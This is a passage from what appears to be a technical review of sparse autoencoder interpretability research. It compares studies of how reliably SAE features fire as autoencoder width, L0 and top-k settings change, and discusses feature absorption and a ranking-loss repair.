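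The studies also differ in their features and texts. Tian and colleagues excluded features that were rare or needed long contexts, while Han and colleagues drew theirs at random. In Tian and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1-mini stayed close to the activating examples. He and colleagues prompted for different aspects and variations of what the label described, which is a harder test if the label is even slightly too broad.

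The threshold is only part of the explanation. He et al. ran a second test on the same labels with a much looser criterion. A label passed if five sentences written from it activated the feature more strongly, on average, than five unrelated sentences. Neuronpedia's default labels still failed for 30% to 62% of features, depending on the layer. SAE features rarely fire on unrelated text, so in most of these failures, probably none of the five sentences written from the label activated the feature.

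With SAEExplainer's labels, the average failure rate on this test fell from about 43% to 27%. The features were the same, so the improvement must come from the labels, although some of it may come from labels that are merely narrower. The remaining failures could be due to labels that are still wrong or to features that do not fire when they should.

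## Why wider autoencoders may have less reliable features

A wider SAE has room for features with narrower meanings, but those features may fire less reliably. Tian and colleagues ran their example-based test on 29 Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with widths from 65,000 to a million and L0 between 20 and 200. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 at the smallest width and 0.85 to 0.87 at the largest, so features failed to fire on about 7% of new texts at the smallest width and about 14% at the largest. The ranges don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be chance variation between SAEs. At any given width, SAEs with a higher L0 had slightly higher sensitivity.

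Tian and colleagues also compared smaller SAEs of seven types, for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, at an L0 of about 80, and found the decline with width in all seven. One type was the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* to reduce the problems of greater width. These smaller SAEs provide weaker evidence about width itself, because Karvonen and colleagues trained them all on the same amount of data. A typical feature in a wide SAE therefore fired fewer times during training, and longer training might have reduced the gap.

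### The features behind the averages

The averages cover only features that passed Tian and colleagues' two filters, and the wider the SAE, the fewer features passed:

| Width | Features evaluated | Features remaining | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 2,336 | 1,144 | 51.0% |
| 131,000 | 2,438 | 990 | 59.4% |
| 262,000 | 2,381 | 798 | 66.6% |
| 524,000 | 2,339 | 629 | 73.2% |
| 1 million | 2,278 | 485 | 78.8% |

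Tian and colleagues started with 2,500 features per SAE, so most of the removed features seem to have been dropped because they failed on their own shortened examples, not because they were too rare.

The filter probably didn't create the decline. It favours simple features that need little context, and it was most selective in the widest SAEs, yet the features that passed in those SAEs were less reliable. But the removed features might work well on full-length documents, which could change the averages for whole SAEs considerably. Suppose that at 65,000 features the removed ones are as reliable as the rest, at 0.93. The million-feature SAEs would match that overall only if their removed features averaged about 0.95, well above the 0.86 of those that passed. That seems unlikely, but nobody has measured how reliable the removed features are.

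Tian and colleagues repeated the comparison with other cutoffs for the shortened examples, and sensitivity still fell with width. They also checked whether wider SAEs did worse only because their features fire less often. They weighted the features so that every SAE had the same distribution of firing frequencies, and average sensitivity still fell with width and rose with L0. Neither check accounts for the features that the filter removed, because those features have no score.

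The features in a wide SAE may also be harder to imitate. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE with one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". That distinction is easy to see in fifteen snippets, but a million-feature SAE may make much finer distinctions that GPT-4.1-mini could miss. Human annotators confirmed that most failing texts resembled the examples, but Tian and colleagues did not report the ratings by width. Some of the decline could therefore come from texts that fall just outside increasingly narrow features.

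### How a specific feature can silence a general one

Features can fail to fire on matching texts because of what Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption, which becomes more common as autoencoders get wider. It can occur when one concept always implies another, as algebra implies math.

Suppose that a model represents math by a direction $m$ and algebra by a direction $a$, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The model's activity is $m + a$ on an algebra token and $m$ on any other math token. The natural solution is one feature per direction, with both firing on algebra. But the algebra feature can also supply a share $\delta$ of the math direction, so that it contributes $a + \delta m$, while the math feature responds to $m - \delta a$. On an algebra token, the math feature's activation is then

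$$(m - \delta a)\cdot(m + a) = 1 - \delta$$

and the two features together reconstruct

$$(1-\delta)\,m + (a + \delta m) = m + a$$

The reconstruction is perfect for any $\delta$ from 0 to 1, but the activations add up to $2 - \delta$, so the sparsity penalty is lowest at $\delta = 1$. At that point the algebra feature includes both directions and the math feature does not fire on algebra.

If 10% of tokens are about math and a fifth of those are about algebra, full absorption cuts the average sum of activations from 0.12 to 0.10 and the math feature's sensitivity from 1 to 0.8. In an SAE too narrow to have an algebra feature, the math feature has to fire on algebra, because no other feature can supply the math direction. A wider SAE may have features for algebra, geometry and statistics, and each of them can fire in place of the math feature on some tokens.

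Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training a tiny SAE on four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one clean feature for each. When a specific concept occurred only together with a more general one, the general concept's feature stopped firing whenever the specific concept was present. If the specific concept also occurred alone 5% of the time, the general feature still fired when both were present, but with an activation of 0.67 instead of 1.00, which Tian and colleagues' test would count as a success.

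Training does not always reach the solution with the lowest penalty. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with nested concepts and found no merged features. But none of the SAEs recovered all the true concepts, and they used about ten times as many active features as the data required. These runs covered only ten of 165 planned settings, but they suggest that the training objective alone is not enough to predict what a trained SAE will do.

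### Absorption in a real SAE

Direct evidence of absorption in SAEs for language models comes mostly from spelling. In one Gemma Scope SAE of width 16,000, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect tokens starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.81. The feature did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word. A feature for "short" fired instead.

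The "short" feature was only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the S feature was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" feature, the model's preference for the answer "S" fell far more than when they switched off any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. So the SAE still contained the first-letter information, but in the "short" feature rather than the S feature that a person would check.

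To measure how common this is, they took the tokens whose first letter a linear probe identified correctly. The absorption rate is the share of these tokens on which the letter's own features do not fire and a single other feature clearly supplies the letter. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. In the blog post *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák repeated the measurement on Gemma 2 2B at a width of 16,000. The rate was 12.7% at an L0 of 22 and 1.0% at an L0 of 445. Such rates are probably underestimates, because they leave out cases where several other features together supply the letter or where the letter's own features fire weakly.

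### Whether absorption explains the decline

Absorption fits the pattern that Tian and colleagues found, since it increases with width and decreases with L0, while sensitivity does the opposite. But they did not test whether absorption causes the decline in sensitivity, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

The example-based test can detect only some kinds of absorption. It would probably not reveal that an algebra feature was firing in place of a broader feature on every algebra text. It is better suited to finding scattered exceptions such as "short", since a model asked for more words starting with S might well include that word.

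Results from Matryoshka SAEs also suggest that absorption is only part of the explanation. These SAEs contain nested sets of features, and training requires each set to reconstruct the model's activity on its own. The smallest set in the standard design has 1/32 of the features, so it has to cover general concepts without most of the specific features. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption worsened with width in every other architecture but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. The sensitivity of Matryoshka SAEs still fell with width.

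There is also little evidence about absorption outside spelling. Dvořák used two standard metrics to test whether features for capitalised words are absorbed. The first counts absorption when another feature supplies most of the concept's direction, and it gave a rate of 12%, against 3% for random directions. The second also requires that the model use that feature for its answer, as in the "short" experiment, and it showed no absorption in 727 tokens. This is a small result from a personal blog, but it shows how much an estimate of absorption can depend on the metric.

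Tian and colleagues could test this directly and fairly easily, because they already have thousands of texts on which a feature failed to fire. They could check whether a more specific feature supplied the missing direction on those texts. The near-zero correlation they found between sensitivity and decoder similarity doesn't rule out absorption, because an absorbing feature need not point in nearly the same direction as the general one. The "short" feature's similarity to the "starts with S" direction, for example, was only 0.12.

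### Losing a place among the top k

Huang and colleagues propose a different cause for TopK SAEs, which has more to do with the number of active features (*k*) than with width. They trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 and measured paraphrase sensitivity using GPT-4o rewordings that they checked by hand. When they raised the width from 3,072 to 12,288 and *k* from 32 to 128, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of common features fell only from 0.998 to 0.956.

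To separate the two changes, they trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of *k*, using three random seeds for each. These are the average sensitivities of rare features:

| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width = 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising *k* lowered reliability by 14.8 percentage points, while the averages for the three widths differed by only 1.9 points and showed no steady trend. Reconstruction improved as *k* rose, so choosing *k* by reconstruction alone would have meant picking the least reliable rare features.

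Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to features having nearly equal scores around the cutoff. A feature can drop out because others overtake it, even if its own score barely changes. With *k* at 128, the scores just above and just below the cutoff differed by less than 0.01 on 54% of texts, compared with 10% at *k* = 32. In one case, paraphrasing a sentence about the band BIGBANG moved a feature from 128th place to 155th. The active features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those farthest from it dropped out 0.6% of the time.

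This is good evidence that weak activations are fragile, but weaker evidence that competition between features is the cause. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a JumpReLU SAE, where features do not compete for places. Features nearest their thresholds dropped out 61.8% of the time, compared with 1.5% for those farthest away. A simpler explanation for the effect of *k* is that a larger *k* lets in more weak activations, which are easily lost under any activation rule.

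Most of the same features may still be active after a paraphrase. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) varied the script, language, wording and meaning of 300 sentences and compared the sets of active features in Gemma 3 27B. The sets overlapped substantially even when the surface form changed completely. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' result, because two sets can overlap heavily and still differ on the one rare feature someone is monitoring.

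### A repair that worked on one model

Huang and colleagues then tried to keep features from dropping out by adding a term to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{i}\,\big[\gamma - (a_i(x') - B(x'))\big]_+$$

Here $i$ ranges over the features active on the original text, $a_i(x')$ is a feature's score on the paraphrase, and $B(x')$ is a smoothed average of the eight scores just below the cutoff. The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero, so a feature adds to the loss unless its score on the paraphrase exceeds $B(x')$ by at least $\gamma$ (0.01 in the paper). The weight $\lambda$ controls how much this penalty counts relative to reconstruction.

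The sensitivity of rare features rose by 12.3 points on the texts used to choose the settings. On 856 held-out texts, a fairer test, it rose by 8.8 points, from 0.467 to 0.555. Reconstruction error hardly changed. A cruder method, which widened the gap at the cutoff for all texts, quadrupled the error and made rare features less sensitive.

On Gemma 2 9B, however, the repair lowered sensitivity by 0.8 points, which is within the noise. Huang and colleagues suggest that the repair had less to fix there because the cutoff was much less crowded.

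Even the GPT-2 gain may be less useful than it looks. In a separate check, the repair raised the share of rare features that stayed active on a true paraphrase from 69.0% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share that were active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text from 45.2% to 50.7%. The gap between the two shares grew by only one point, so most of the improvement came from features firing more readily on any text.

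The 45.2% also affects how to interpret the sensitivity figures. A sensitivity of 0.6 is much less impressive if the same features fire on nearly half of unrelated texts. Huang and colleagues trained the SAE on single tokens but ran it on the model's activity averaged over all the tokens of a text, and features that are rare on single tokens can apparently be quite common on such averages.

The absolute levels are uncertain too. Huang and colleagues report a baseline of 0.585 for the 12,288-feature SAEs in their main results but 0.454 in an appendix, for the same configuration and, they say, the same evaluation procedure. The difference is nearly as large as the effect of *k*, so comparisons within a single experiment are safer than the absolute levels.

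### Opposite results on L0

Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity rises with the number of active features, but Huang and colleagues found that it falls. The type of SAE is unlikely to fully explain the disagreement, since Tian and colleagues saw the same general rise in their smaller SAEs, which included TopK ones. The studies also differ in many other ways. Huang and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs had at most 12,288 features and trained on only 10 million tokens, whereas Chanin and colleagues used 500 million for the SAEs they trained themselves.

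The two groups also studied different features. Huang and colleagues call a feature rare if it fires between 0.5% and 5% of the time. Tian and colleagues' minimum frequency is more than 600 times lower. In a million-feature SAE with an L0 of 107, the average feature fires on about 0.01% of tokens, so Huang and colleagues' averages would exclude nearly all its features as too rare. Even in the GPT-2 SAEs, those averages excluded about three-quarters of the working features.

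Both results could hold for the same SAE, because the tests start from different texts. Suppose a feature ranks 20th on its clearest texts and 110th on many fainter ones, and rewording can move it by up to 30 places. With *k* at 32, it is active only on the clear texts, and some rewordings push it below the cutoff. With *k* at 128, it stays active through every rewording of the clear texts, but it is now also active on the faint ones, where rewording often deactivates it. Tian and colleagues' test would show an improvement because it relies mostly on a feature's strongest examples. Huang and colleagues average over all the texts on which a feature is active, so they could find a decline. Running both tests on the same SAEs would show whether this explanation is right.

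A higher L0 may also raise sensitivity but lower precision. In Chanin and colleagues' spelling task, low-L0 SAEs had letter features with high precision and low sensitivity, and high-L0 SAEs had the reverse. Tian and colleagues did not measure precision across SAEs, so some of the sensitivity gain they found at higher L0 may come from features that also fire on more irrelevant text.

The disagreement about width is smaller than the GPT-2 results suggest. When Huang and colleagues widened their SAEs for Gemma 2 9B from 16,384 to 65,536 features and kept *k* at 64, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.672 to 0.647. Crowding cannot explain this drop, because the share of texts with a very narrow gap at the cutoff stayed at about 18.5%. The result comes from three SAEs at each width, and almost half of the features in the wider ones never fired.
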